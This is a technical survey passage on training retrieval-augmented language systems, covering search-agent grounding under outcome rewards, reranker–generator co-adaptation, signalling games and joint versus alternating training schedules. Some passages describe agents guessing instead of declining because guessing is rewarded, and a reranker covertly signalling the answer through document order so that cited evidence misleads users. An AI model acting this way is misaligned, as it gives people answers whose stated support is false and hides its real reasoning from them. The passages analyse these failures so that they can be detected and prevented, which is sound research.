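*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that retrieved evidence supported a larger share of the reasoning steps when a model was given a few examples in its prompt than when it was trained with reinforcement learning. But even the best score was only 0.27, so weak support also occurs without reinforcement learning.

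In *EchoSpec* (2026), outcome training also made an agent less willing to say that it did not know, even when the evidence was missing. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, a 7-billion-parameter agent declined to answer 47% of the time before training and 3% to 14% afterwards, in three runs of up to 100 steps. This is because declining earns no reward, while a guess might be right. However, all the tested models declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so refusals were never a reliable sign of attention to the documents.

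### Changing a fact

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results that count against a general claim of neglect. The researchers took questions that an agent had searched for and answered correctly, replaced the key fact in the retrieved text, and measured how often the agent kept its original answer. On Natural Questions, a 3-billion-parameter model kept its answer 6.9% of the time when only prompted to search, and 4.9% after training with Search-R1. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model and on 2WikiMultihopQA. Outcome training therefore made these agents more responsive to the text.

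This test leaves out questions the agent answered without searching, where reliance on memory would be most obvious. The Search-R1 version that Cheng and colleagues used also gave a bonus for correct direct answers, so its reward differed slightly from the usual one. To measure whether a search was necessary, they ask the current model the same question with retrieval turned off. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered about 14% of Natural Questions correctly this way. Skipping the search on those questions is sensible and saves computation.

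Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, test each step of a search instead of the final answer. They calculate how likely the model was to write its next step $a$, which has $m$ tokens, and repeat the calculation while blocking the model's attention to the passages $E$ it has just retrieved:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid h, E) - \log \pi(a \mid h, E\text{ masked})\Big],$$

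where $h$ is the earlier text. A score near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the same step without the passages. Guo and colleagues use the score as a reward alongside the correctness of the final answer. It measures influence, not sound judgment, so a misleading passage can produce a high score. A passage that correctly confirms what the model already expected may produce a low one.

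### Tracking retrieval during training

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured retrieval separately from answers. For an outcome-trained 3-billion-parameter agent, 23.4% of searches had an obvious flaw: the agent had answered without searching, repeated a query or written an invalid one. The researchers then trained an agent by rewarding it first for retrieving text that contained the answer and afterwards for answering correctly. Flawed searches fell to 7.0%, and the share of questions with the answer in the retrieved text rose from 59.5% to 64.5%, so outcome training had left room for better retrieval. But reliance on memory can explain only part of the problem, because two thirds of the outcome-trained agent's retrieval failures involved none of these flaws.

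Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, connect such failures to GRPO's formula. Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts at a question and a fraction $p$ of them retrieve text that contains the answer. Let $\Delta$ be the success rate of those attempts minus that of the others, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantages of the attempts that found evidence then add up to

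$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta.$$

Apart from the factor $n/\sigma$, this is the earlier gradient on the good document set, with $\Delta$ in place of the 0.5. Suppose four of eight attempts find evidence and three of those succeed, while only one of the other four does. The advantages of the attempts that found evidence then sum to +2. If the agent learns to answer from memory and three of the four attempts without evidence succeed, the sum is zero. If all four succeed, it is about −1.5, and GRPO on balance penalises the attempts that found evidence.

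The formula describes total advantages and does not fully determine how the agent's searches will change, so Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of training. They compared Search-R1 with their own method, GCA, which gives more credit to searches that find evidence and less to correct answers that bypass evidence the agent could have found. It changes each token's advantage by at most 10%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were:

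| Questions | Measure | Before training | Search-R1 | GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-dataset average | Evidence found | 43.0% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| | Exact match | 14.0% | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| MuSiQue | Evidence found | 25.8% | 21.9% | 47.5% |
| | Exact match | 4.2% | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| Bamboogle | Evidence found | 35.2% | 19.2% | 52.8% |
| | Exact match | 12.0% | 28.0% | 39.2% |

On MuSiQue and Bamboogle, outcome training made the agent answer better while finding evidence less often. The drop on Bamboogle is large, but that dataset has only 125 questions. Averaged across all datasets, the agent's retrieval improved slightly. A 30-billion-parameter model found evidence more often after outcome training on every dataset, rising from 57.2% to 65.1% on average. Larger models usually remember more facts, so good memory alone does not seem to cause the decline. Before training, the larger model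 was also better at using evidence, which would have helped keep $\Delta$ high.

GCA's results suggest that weak pressure on retrieval had made the smaller model less accurate. Exact match was 5.7 points higher on average with GCA than with Search-R1. When the agent had found evidence, it answered correctly about as often with GCA (66.2%) as with Search-R1 (66.0%), so most of the improvement came from finding evidence more often.

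## Do jointly trained components still work with other partners?

Engineers often replace one part of a retrieval system and keep the rest, for example when a better language model comes out. If the reranker was trained alongside the old model, some of what it learned may not help the new one.

### Measuring the fit between partners

Co-adaptation means that components become fitted to each other, so that they lose part of their skill with a different partner. One way to measure it is to train two reranker-generator pairs separately and then exchange partners. Let $u_{ij}$ be the average reward with the reranker from pair $i$ and the generator from pair $j$. The cost of the exchange is

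$$C = \frac{u_{11}+u_{22}}{2} - \frac{u_{12}+u_{21}}{2}.$$

In the earlier example where the key document comes first or last, the pair that settles on "first" earns 0.8, the pair that settles on "last" earns 0.6, and mismatched partners earn 0.2. The matched pairs average 0.7, so $C = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. Both rerankers found the key document and both generators could read it, so the components co-adapted without compensating for each other's errors.

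Generators can also compensate for poor documents when $C$ is zero, for example if both answer from memory and earn 0.75 with either reranker. A generator that skips the first document because the reranker it was trained with tends to put a misleading one there compensates for poor documents and also makes $C$ nonzero.

This measure differs from the interaction in CoRAG's component swaps, where Song and colleagues replaced trained models with the original ones. A positive interaction there could mean that the models share habits or that a better reader gets more out of better documents. Exchanging partners between two trained pairs rules out the second explanation if the pairs are about equally skilled.

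### Information and co-adaptation in signalling games

Research on how artificial agents develop a language gives the clearest formal account of co-adaptation. In a Lewis signalling game, a speaker sees an object $x$ and sends a message $m$, and a listener tries to reconstruct $x$ from $m$. Both receive the same reward. The symbols have no meaning at first, so the speaker and listener have to develop a code together.

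Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, split the shared loss into two parts. Let $\rho_\phi(x \mid m)$ be the probability that the listener gives to object $x$ after message $m$. Let $\rho^*(x \mid m)$ be the true probability, which follows from the speaker's habits by Bayes' rule and is what an ideal listener would predict. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \rho_\phi(x \mid m)\big] = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho_\phi(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}.$$

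The information loss is how uncertain even an ideal listener would remain about the object. It is zero if every message refers to exactly one object. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the actual listener is from the ideal one.

Suppose there are two equally likely objects, and the speaker always sends A for the first and B for the second. The information loss is zero. A listener that gives the right object a probability of 0.9 has a loss of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. A listener that learned the opposite code from another speaker gives the right object a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 2.30. The messages are equally informative in both cases, so the whole difference is co-adaptation loss.

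Only the co-adaptation loss trains the listener, because the listener cannot change what the messages contain. The speaker learns from both parts of the loss. It has to make its messages unambiguous and suit them to what its current listener understands.

### Overfitting to a partner

Rita and colleagues tested this with objects that had six attributes, each with ten possible values. The agents trained on only 4,000 of the million possible objects. To separate the two losses, they froze the speaker and trained a new "probe" listener on its messages until the probe stopped improving. The probe's loss estimates the information loss, and the original listener's extra loss estimates the co-adaptation loss.

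The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker described new objects unambiguously, but its partner could not interpret the descriptions.

This overfitting also made the speaker's language worse. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a new listener on the speaker's messages about the training objects, then tested how many attributes of unseen objects it could reconstruct. The new listener scored 0.58 when the speaker had been trained in the ordinary way, with speaker and listener learning continuously together. It scored 0.95 when the speaker's original listener had been retrained from scratch after every speaker update, stopping before it overfitted. Retraining the listener so often takes a lot of computation, but standard ways of limiting overfitting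 also helped, and the best combination reached 0.87.

Fitting the speaker to a listener is still useful. When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's training, its score on new objects fell by about 15 points. The harm came from fitting a listener that had memorised its training data, and it was greatest when data were scarce. In a game with ImageNet photographs, restarting the listener raised the score from 0.51 to 0.64 with a hundredth of the training images, but only from 0.96 to 0.98 with all of them.

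### From messages to documents

In a retrieval system, the reranker corresponds to the speaker, the selected documents to the message, and the generator to the listener. The comparison is loose in several ways:

- Documents have a meaning before training starts, and a pretrained generator can already read them. This leaves less room for a private code, though the pair can still develop habits about the order, length or style of documents.
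- The speaker sees the object it has to describe, but nobody tells the reranker the right answer.
- The generator sees the question as well as the documents, and it may know the answer already.

Because of the last difference, the formula is informative only for generators with limited knowledge. If every question has one right answer, an ideal listener could learn to answer from the question alone, and the information loss would be zero whichever documents the reranker chose. The probe experiment is easier to adapt. Researchers could freeze a jointly trained reranker, train a new generator on the documents it selects, and compare the new generator with the old one.

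The Reinforced Ranker-Reader offers a partial test. Its ranker did better with the reader trained alongside it than with a separately trained one. This could be because the two had adapted to each other or because the jointly trained reader was better overall.

### Queries and documents that converge on the same words

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, trained one language model to add words to every document in advance and to each query when it arrives. A fixed search method then compares the expanded queries and documents. The reward is NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. It does not depend on a generated answer. CoGR, a similar system in *It Takes Two to Match* (2026), uses separate models for documents and queries.

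The value of a query expansion depends on how the documents were expanded, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of documents. Liu and colleagues therefore pick one expanded version of each document at random and score every version of the query against that set. They repeat this several times and average the results.

The averages still contain a little sampling noise. If all versions of a text are equally good, their rewards differ only by this noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as real ones. The researchers therefore subtract the group's mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

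They compared joint training with training for each side alone on NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents. They used both word matching (BM25) and vector search (BGE):

| Expansion | BM25 | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.368 |
| Both sides, untrained model | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| Queries only, trained | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| Documents only, trained | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| Both sides, trained separately | 0.388 | 0.372 |
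| Both sides, trained together | 0.403 | 0.384 |

With BGE, adding the separately trained document expansions to the trained queries lowered the score from 0.379 to 0.372. The queries had been trained with unexpanded documents, and the document expansions with unexpanded queries, so the two did not work well together.

In one example, a search for "carcinogens" should find a document about polonium-210, a radioactive substance. The other models added words such as "DNA" and "genetic mutation" to the query, and "radiation" and "radioactivity" to the document, which are sensible but don't match. The jointly trained model added "radiation" and "risk" to both. Across the whole dataset, joint training with BM25 lowered the cross-entropy between query words and document words from 10.3 to 9.5, while training one side alone lowered it only to about 10.0 or 10.1. Lower cross-entropy means the queries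 and documents use more similar vocabulary.

This is good evidence that the two sides became fitted to each other, but not that they developed a vocabulary that only they can use. "Radiation" is an ordinary word that could also match another system's queries. With BM25, models trained on scientific claims or financial questions also beat the untrained model on NFCorpus, so the shared vocabulary was not specific to one collection. The same model wrote both expansions, which makes agreement easier than it would be between two separate models. A more direct test of co-adaptation would pair the jointly trained query expansions with separately trained document expansions, but the published comparison doesn't include that pairing.

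### A reranker that works with other readers

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RRPO, trains a reranker on the answers of a frozen generator, which they call the reader. The reranker picks documents one at a time, and after each pick the reader answers from the documents chosen so far. RRPO compares the reward for this answer with the reward for the reader's answer from the original reranker's choices, so the new reranker learns to improve on the original.

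The researchers trained one reranker on feedback from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and another on feedback from the 7-billion-parameter version. They then tried both with readers of three sizes. The exact-match scores on HotpotQA were:

| Reader | Original reranker | Trained with 3B reader | Trained with 7B reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 22.59 | 23.36 | 23.66 |
| 7B | 28.24 | 29.47 | 30.03 |
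| 14B | 31.83 | 33.09 | 33.26 |

The 3B reader did slightly better with the reranker trained for the 7B reader than with the one trained for itself. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the rerankers had mainly learned the quirks of their own readers. The larger model probably gave cleaner feedback about which documents help. Wu and colleagues also found gains with models from other developers, including Llama-3.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o, and with two differently worded prompts.

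However, RRPO is not joint training, because the reader was frozen and could not adapt to the reranker. Training also penalised the reranker for moving far from its original version, which was already general-purpose. And because the reranker scores each document on its own, it has little scope to learn conventions about how documents fit together. The result shows that training a reranker on one model's answers need not make it specialised, but training the generator at the same time could still make the pair more specialised.

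Zhang and colleagues found earlier that passages chosen for their usefulness to one model helped other models less than human-labelled passages did. Those selections reflected what a model already knew about each question. A reranker has to learn rules that work across thousands of questions, which may average out much of this variation and so explain the transfer.

### One ranker for many generators

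Another way to limit a component's dependence on one partner is to train it with several. In *Towards a Search Engine for Machines*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) trained a single reranker for 18 retrieval-augmented systems, which combined three small language-model designs with six datasets for question answering, fact checking and filling in missing facts. Each system processed the returned documents one at a time. The reranker learned from the system's performance with each document to put the successful ones first, while the systems stayed unchanged.

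The average score was 55.38 with BM25 alone, 59.86 when each system had its own reranker, and 60.85 with the shared one. The shared reranker was significantly better for 11 of the 18 systems and not significantly worse for any. It also had far more training data than the individual rerankers, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than from the variety of partners.

Two other comparisons suggest that the partner mattered little. Telling the reranker which system had sent the query raised the average only from 60.81 to 60.85, although this information should have helped if the systems needed very different documents. The reranker also worked with language models it had never trained with. Compared with BM25, it raised exact match on Natural Questions from 15.2% to 21.3% with Mistral and from 11.1% to 16.6% with Llama 2. But rerankers trained on feedback from only the three systems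 that used the same dataset did about equally well with these new models.

When the task changed, the shared reranker did not significantly improve long answers or entity linking (matching a name to the right encyclopedia entry), whether or not it had trained with the language model.

A follow-up paper, *Learning to Rank for Multiple Retrieval-Augmented Models through Iterative Utility Maximization* (2024), repeats the process in rounds. In each round, the systems give feedback on the ranker's current results, and the ranker learns from that feedback before producing the next set. This lets the ranker learn from documents that its earlier version would not have returned.

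### Giving away the answer through the choice of documents

Co-adaptation can also make a system's evidence misleading. The beer-review experiments suggested that a selector can signal an answer through its choice of items, regardless of their content. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. A selector received the whole image and passed a single pixel to a predictor, which had to name the digit. After joint training, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

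The selector recognised the digit itself and chose a pixel in a different position for each one. The predictor learned to identify the digit from that position, although the pixel's value alone reveals almost nothing about it. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises every extra feature selected, the best solution for such a pair selects at most one feature.

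To detect the code, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels. Because it wasn't trained on the selector's choices, it could learn only from the pixels themselves. Its accuracy on the selected pixels was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector with this kind of predictor from the start. REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and EVAL-X still reached 86.7% on the pixels REAL-X selected.

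Training a new predictor on the selected pixels would not have exposed the problem, because the new predictor could learn the code too. The probe experiment proposed above for rerankers has the same weakness. A test for hidden signals needs a generator that has never been trained on that reranker's choices.

Suppose a user asks whether two films come from the same country. A reranker that can work out the answer might put the older film's page first for "yes" and the newer film's page first for "no", and the generator might learn to infer the answer from this order. A user who opens the cited pages would find that both are about the right films, and would have to check whether the pages state the countries to notice that they do not support the answer. If the reranker makes a mistake, the generator may repeat it even when the pages contradict it.

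A less obvious problem is missing evidence. Jethani and colleagues show that a jointly trained selector can leave out a feature it used only to decide which other features to pick. In their synthetic tests, three joint methods selected such features in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected them every time. For the *Jaws* question, a reranker could read the passage that names Spielberg as the director and then pass on only the passage about his birthplace. The answer would be right, but the user would see no evidence that Spielberg directed the film.

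Jethani and colleagues worked with images and synthetic data, and none of the retrieval experiments described so far was designed to detect such signals, so it remains unclear whether they arise in practice. A small reranker that scores documents separately may be unable to work out the answer, and it has no fixed positions to use as a code because the candidates change with every question. A large language model that reranks all the candidates together would have more scope to send such signals. CoRAG's generator cannot have relied much on a code in the documents' order, since shuffling them hardly changed its accuracy.

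Random selection during training makes such codes harder to learn but may not eliminate them. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) notes that no earlier method of this kind could guarantee that its selections carried no hidden information about the label or the features left out.

### When a better part makes the system worse

Even without a private code, replacing a component with a better one can harm the whole system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement. It occurs when a new version of one model does better on its own test, but a model that uses its output does worse, even after retraining on the new output.

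In one system for self-driving cars, one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and another uses the estimates to detect cars. A new distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even though it was retrained to use the new model. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

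The new estimates also made one pedestrian detector worse, for a different reason. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When it trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its average precision from 30.53 to 34.20, which shows that the new estimates contained better information that the detector had not originally learned to use.

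A reranker upgrade could fail in similar ways. It might raise the average relevance score but drop the few documents the generator needs, or it might supply better documents that the generator hasn't been trained to use. Wu and colleagues assume the models train separately. Joint training should make the first problem less likely, because the reranker learns from the answers instead of a relevance score.

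Joint training adds the risk of co-adaptation. Suppose a reranker and generator have settled on placing the key document last. A new reranker that places it first lowers the reward initially, but retraining the generator raises the reward above its old level. An engineer who tests the new reranker only with the old generator would reject a good upgrade. A self-defeating improvement, by contrast, still lowers the reward after retraining. To tell the two apart, engineers need to measure answer quality before and after retraining the generator. If several generators share the reranker, each needs its own test, since an update that helps one may harm another.

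## Is it better to train both at once, in turn, or only one?

Engineers can update a retriever and a generator in the same step, train them in turn, train each on its own data, or train one and freeze the other. Both can learn from the answers even if they update in different steps.

### Four systems, several schedules

Lawton and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They built four systems by pairing two small retrievers (MiniLM and MPNet) with two generators (Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B), and trained each system for one pass through HotpotQA or PopQA. They did not use reinforcement learning. Joint training maximised the likelihood of the reference answer with the RAG-Token formula. Two-phase training used the same formula but trained the generator first, with the retriever frozen, and then the retriever, with the generator frozen. Independent training paired a retriever trained on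 labelled passages with a generator trained on the original retriever's results. The averages over the four systems were:

| Training | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA Recall@5 | Hours | PopQA F1 | PopQA Recall@5 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 19.1 | 0 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Retriever only | 20.8 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Generator only | 39.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 34.7 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
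| Independent | 40.2 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 43.2 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint (RAG-Token) | 40.8 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 44.4 | 33.1 | 8.0 |
| Two-phase | 41.3 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 43.7 | 33.3 | 9.4 |

On HotpotQA, nearly all of the improvement comes from training the generator. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things, training the retriever also helps. On both datasets, the three schedules that train both parts score within 1.2 F1 points of each other, and joint training beats two-phase training on only one of the datasets. Lawton and colleagues conclude that the schedules work about equally well and differ mainly in how much compute they need.

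Independent training probably does so well because the two parts' improvements add up. On PopQA, the label-trained retriever adds 8.0 points with the original generator and 8.5 with the trained one. On HotpotQA, it adds 1.0 and 0.8. The retriever's gain is nearly the same with either generator, so adapting the parts to each other would have helped little.

The jointly trained retriever found better documents than the label-trained one, although it used no labels. Its Recall@5 was 2.9 points higher on HotpotQA and 2.3 points higher on PopQA. Part of this lead may come from weak label training, because Lawton and colleagues used batches of only eight questions, which gave the label-trained retriever few wrong passages to compare with the right one.

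Joint training improved retrieval with both retrievers, but it improved answers only with the larger one, MPNet. With MPNet, it raised recall on HotpotQA by about four to five points over independent training, and answer F1 by 1.5 to 2.2 points. With MiniLM, recall rose by one to two points, but F1 fell by 0.3 points with one generator and 1.2 with the other.

The comparison may understate what joint training can do. Each part has a learning rate, which sets the size of its updates, and Lawton and colleagues considered nine values. Two-phase training can test the nine values for each part in turn, which takes 18 runs, but joint training requires testing every pair, which takes 81. On HotpotQA, this would take about 550 hours per system for two-phase training and 4,000 for joint training. They therefore gave joint training the rates that had worked best in two-phase training, which may not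 suit two parts that are updated together. They also chose the rates on the same validation questions they used for the final scores, which gave an advantage to the other schedules because joint training's rates were not tuned on those questions.

### The trouble with a changing partner

Each part's update is calculated to raise the reward if the other part stays the same, but when both update at once, neither stays the same. In the earlier example about where to put the key document, the reward is 0.8 if the reranker and the generator both choose "first", 0.6 if both choose "last" and 0.2 if they differ.

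Suppose the reranker puts the relevant document first but the generator relies on the last document, and the reward is 0.2. The reward would rise to 0.6 if only the reranker switched, or to 0.8 if only the generator did. If both switch at once, they still don't match and the reward stays at 0.2. The same thing can happen at the next update.

Training them in turn prevents this. If each phase improves the reward with the other part frozen, then

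$$J(\theta_k,\phi_k) \;\le\; J(\theta_{k+1},\phi_k) \;\le\; J(\theta_{k+1},\phi_{k+1}),$$

so the reward never falls from one phase to the next. Freezing the generator also keeps its measured success rates valid, and freezing the retriever keeps the stored index current.

However, alternation can stop at any Nash equilibrium, and the order of the phases can decide which one. In the example, the pair settles on "last" with a reward of 0.6 if the reranker trains first, and on "first" with a reward of 0.8 if the generator does. Small simultaneous updates can do better than a badly ordered alternation. If both parts shift their probabilities gradually, in proportion to the slope of the reward, they end on "first", because switching the generator raises the reward more than switching the reranker, so the generator moves faster. Real systems limit the size of each update, so they are closer to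 this gradual case than to the case where both parts switch completely.

### Alternating between queries and items

CoGR, the system in *It Takes Two to Match*, trains two language models in turn so that each has a fixed environment "rather than a moving target". One model writes keywords for search queries, and the other writes keywords for items, such as phone apps. A query retrieves every item that shares a keyword with it. Neither model writes answers, and the reward is the F1 score of the retrieved set, which combines precision and recall against human relevance labels.

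Before reinforcement learning, both models learn a common vocabulary. The untrained model writes keywords for every item, and the query model then learns to produce the keywords that are most common among the items relevant to each query. In each of the five rounds of GRPO that follow, the query model trains against an index of the items' current keywords, and then the item model trains against the queries' new keywords.

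An item's keywords can affect thousands of queries, so the item model receives a difference reward. If the model proposes keywords $S_i$ for item $i$ in place of its current ones, $S_i^{\text{ref}}$, the reward is

$$R_i(S_i) = \sum_q \big[F_1(q;\, S_i) - F_1(q;\, S_i^{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Suppose each query has ten relevant items and currently retrieves eight items, six of them relevant, for an F1 of 0.667. If a new keyword adds a chess app to the results of a query about chess, that query's F1 rises to 0.737. If it also adds the app to the results of an unrelated query, that query's F1 falls to 0.632. Each useful match adds about 0.07 and each useless one subtracts about 0.035, so the keyword is worth adding unless it causes more than twice as many useless matches as useful ones. Queries whose results don't change keep the same F1, so the system does not need to score them.

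The environment still changes somewhat within a phase, however. The reward for each app is calculated as if all other apps kept their old keywords, but the item model rewrites the keywords of all 39,600 apps in that phase.

F1 on the app data rose from about 0.16 to 0.40 over the five rounds, with the largest gain in the first. A version that trained only the query model reached 0.262, compared with 0.396 for the full system. On WANDS, a product-search dataset with 50 test queries, the query-only version scored 0.466 and the full system 0.682. This is good evidence for training both sides rather than one, at least when the frozen side is poor, as the items' initial keywords were here. A question-answering system, by contrast, usually starts with a competent retriever. The published ablations don't include a version that updates both models at once, so we can't tell from them whether alternating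 is better than training both together.

### Updating both at once

*Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) argues against alternation. In its ranking system, the scorer reads the question and 50 candidate documents, followed by the generator's reasoning about them. It then ranks the documents by how much attention each receives from the reasoning. The generator does not write answers, and training uses relevance labels.

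With 4-billion-parameter models, average Recall@3 over nine benchmarks was:

| What they trained | Recall@3 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 71.73 |
| Generator only | 73.25 |
| Scorer only | 76.35 |
| Scorer, then generator with PPO | 76.38 |
| Scorer, then generator with GRPO | 76.31 |
| Both at once, with straight-through gradients | 76.70 |

Reinforcement learning against the frozen scorer achieved almost nothing. Yan and colleagues give three reasons:

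- Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour good outputs that it could already produce, and they think there was no consistent way of writing for it to reinforce.
- The scorer had trained only on the original generator's reasoning, so it could not reward new styles that it had never learned to read.
- The scorer was often the limit. On the difficult questions used for this training, even the best of eight attempts earned an average reward of only 0.684 out of 1.

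The second reason is the main argument for training both at once, because the scorer can then learn to read new styles as the generator produces them. But another scorer phase could also teach it to read them. The experiment trained each part only once, so it did not test repeated alternation.

Another problem with the comparison is that the joint version differed from the staged ones in both its timing and its source of gradients. The joint version's straight-through training estimates, for each word of the reasoning, which replacements would lower the ranking loss, while the reinforcement-learning versions received only one number for the whole text. To isolate the effect of timing, Yan and colleagues would need to finish training the scorer, freeze it, and then train the generator against it with straight-through gradients.

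Straight-through training treats each word separately and ignores how changing one word would alter the words after it, so an update can lower the estimated loss without producing better reasoning. It also requires a differentiable scorer, and a comparison of answer strings is not differentiable.

Joint training scored only 0.35 points higher than training the scorer alone, although training the generator with the original scorer had added 1.52 points. The trained scorer may have learned to compensate somewhat for the untrained generator's reasoning, or there may have been little left to improve.

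### Training the agent and leaving the search engine alone

Many developers of search agents train only the agent. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the search engine as a fixed part of the environment. The agent's only reward is for an exact match on the final answer. The retrieved passages are in the same text as the agent's own words, so training leaves them out of the loss. Otherwise, the updates would also change how likely the agent is to write passages it had only read.

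Training only the language model, with a fixed search engine, works well. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 39.6% exact match on seven datasets, compared with 30.4% for an untrained model that retrieved once and 27.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without search. However, training can still be unstable with a fixed search engine, and most of the Search-R1 runs in the M-ASK experiments eventually collapsed.

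Freezing the search engine also leaves the agent to learn both how to search and how to answer from one reward. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang and colleagues found that search faults, such as skipped or repeated searches, were associated with wrong answers. The 3-billion-parameter agent answered correctly in 19.8% of attempts with a fault and 52.0% of those without. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 17.4% and 56.9%. The faults may not have caused all of this difference, because an agent is more likely to repeat a query when the question is hard.

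Their two-stage method, DeSA, starts with the reward for retrieving text that contains the answer (the recall reward) and then switches to exact match. The scores after each stage show when the improvements came:

| 3-billion-parameter agent | Attempts with a fault | Answer in retrieved text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after the recall stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
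| DeSA after the exact-match stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Faults continued to fall in the second stage, when the reward depended only on the answer. The outcome reward can therefore improve search behaviour if the agent already searches reasonably well. Training on it from the start seems to cause problems partly because the agent does not yet search well enough.

The order of the rewards also mattered. In a separate average with equal weight on each of the seven datasets, exact match was 33.6% for Search-R1, 35.0% with both rewards mixed from the start and 36.3% with DeSA. About half of the gain came from adding the recall reward and half from using it first.

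The first stage can run too long. After about 50 steps, the agent's answers suddenly became worse while recall continued to improve, because the reward didn't depend on answer quality. When Wang and colleagues began the second stage after this point, the agent took much longer to recover. DeSA supports training skills in sequence, but it trains one model with a fixed retriever, so it doesn't test whether to train two separate models in turn.

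### Reranker first, generator second

In *Verbal-R3*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker first and then a generator. The reranker scores each passage from 1 to 5 and writes a short note on how the passage relates to the query. It learned to do this by imitating a model with 120 billion parameters. They then froze the reranker and trained the generator with GRPO. At each search, the reranker reads 15 passages, and the generator receives the notes on the best three instead of the passages.

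With a 3-billion-parameter generator, Verbal-R3 averaged 45.4% exact match over seven datasets, compared with 38.8% for Search-R1. A version with the same reranker that gave the generator full passages instead of notes reached 42.7%. Better ranking therefore accounts for about four points of the gain, and the notes account for the rest. Verbal-R3 also uses a second 3-billion-parameter model, but the pair still beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, which scored 41.9%.

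The generator's training seems to have mattered as well. An already trained Search-R1 agent scored 41.9% when Park and colleagues gave it notes from the 120-billion-parameter model. The generator trained with notes did better, although its notes came from a much smaller model.

With a single pass, the reranker never learns from the generator's failures. If a note misrepresents a passage, the generator can't check the original, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such errors accumulate over repeated searches.

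### Repeated rounds for a search agent

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, return to the retriever after training the agent, and then repeat the cycle. The agent first trains with PPO while the retriever is fixed. It then attempts the training questions again, and its queries become training data for the retriever. For each query, the system does the following:

1. The current retriever finds 20 candidate passages.
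2. A 72-billion-parameter language model scores each passage from 0 to 100 for relevance to the query.
3. The agent continues from each passage separately until it gives a final answer.
4. The system ranks passages that led to a right answer above the others and uses relevance to break ties.
5. The top passage becomes the positive example if it led to a right answer and scored at least 60 for relevance. Otherwise, the system discards the query.

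Step 3 takes a lot of computation, but it compares the passages fairly because the agent and everything before the passage are the same each time. A fair comparison would be harder if the agent were also changing.

The results make it possible to see what each phase added. Average exact match on seven datasets was:

| | Original retriever (E5) | Retriever after round 1 | Retriever after round 2 |
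|---|---|---|---|
| Agent after round 1 | 39.64 | 42.26 | – |
| Agent after round 2 | 41.74 | 44.14 | 45.00 |

The first new retriever added 2.6 points with the earlier agent and 2.4 with the later one. The later agent scored about two points higher than the earlier one with either retriever. As in the comparison by Lawton and colleagues, the gains are mostly additive, with little sign that the retriever and the agent had come to depend on each other.

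The returns also diminished quickly. The second retriever phase added 0.86 points, and more than half of that came from the small Bamboogle dataset. Without Bamboogle, the gain was about 0.5 points. A third round made the results slightly worse.

As in CoSearch, relevance was at least as useful a signal as the correctness of the final answer. After one round, removing relevance lowered the average by 1.7 points, and removing answer correctness lowered it by 1.1. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with simultaneous training.

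### When each choice makes sense

If labelled passages are available and the system retrieves only once, independent training is a sensible default. On HotpotQA, it took a little over half as long as joint training and scored 0.6 points lower. Without labelled passages, Lawton and colleagues recommend joint training if good learning rates are already known, and two-phase training if they still need to be found.

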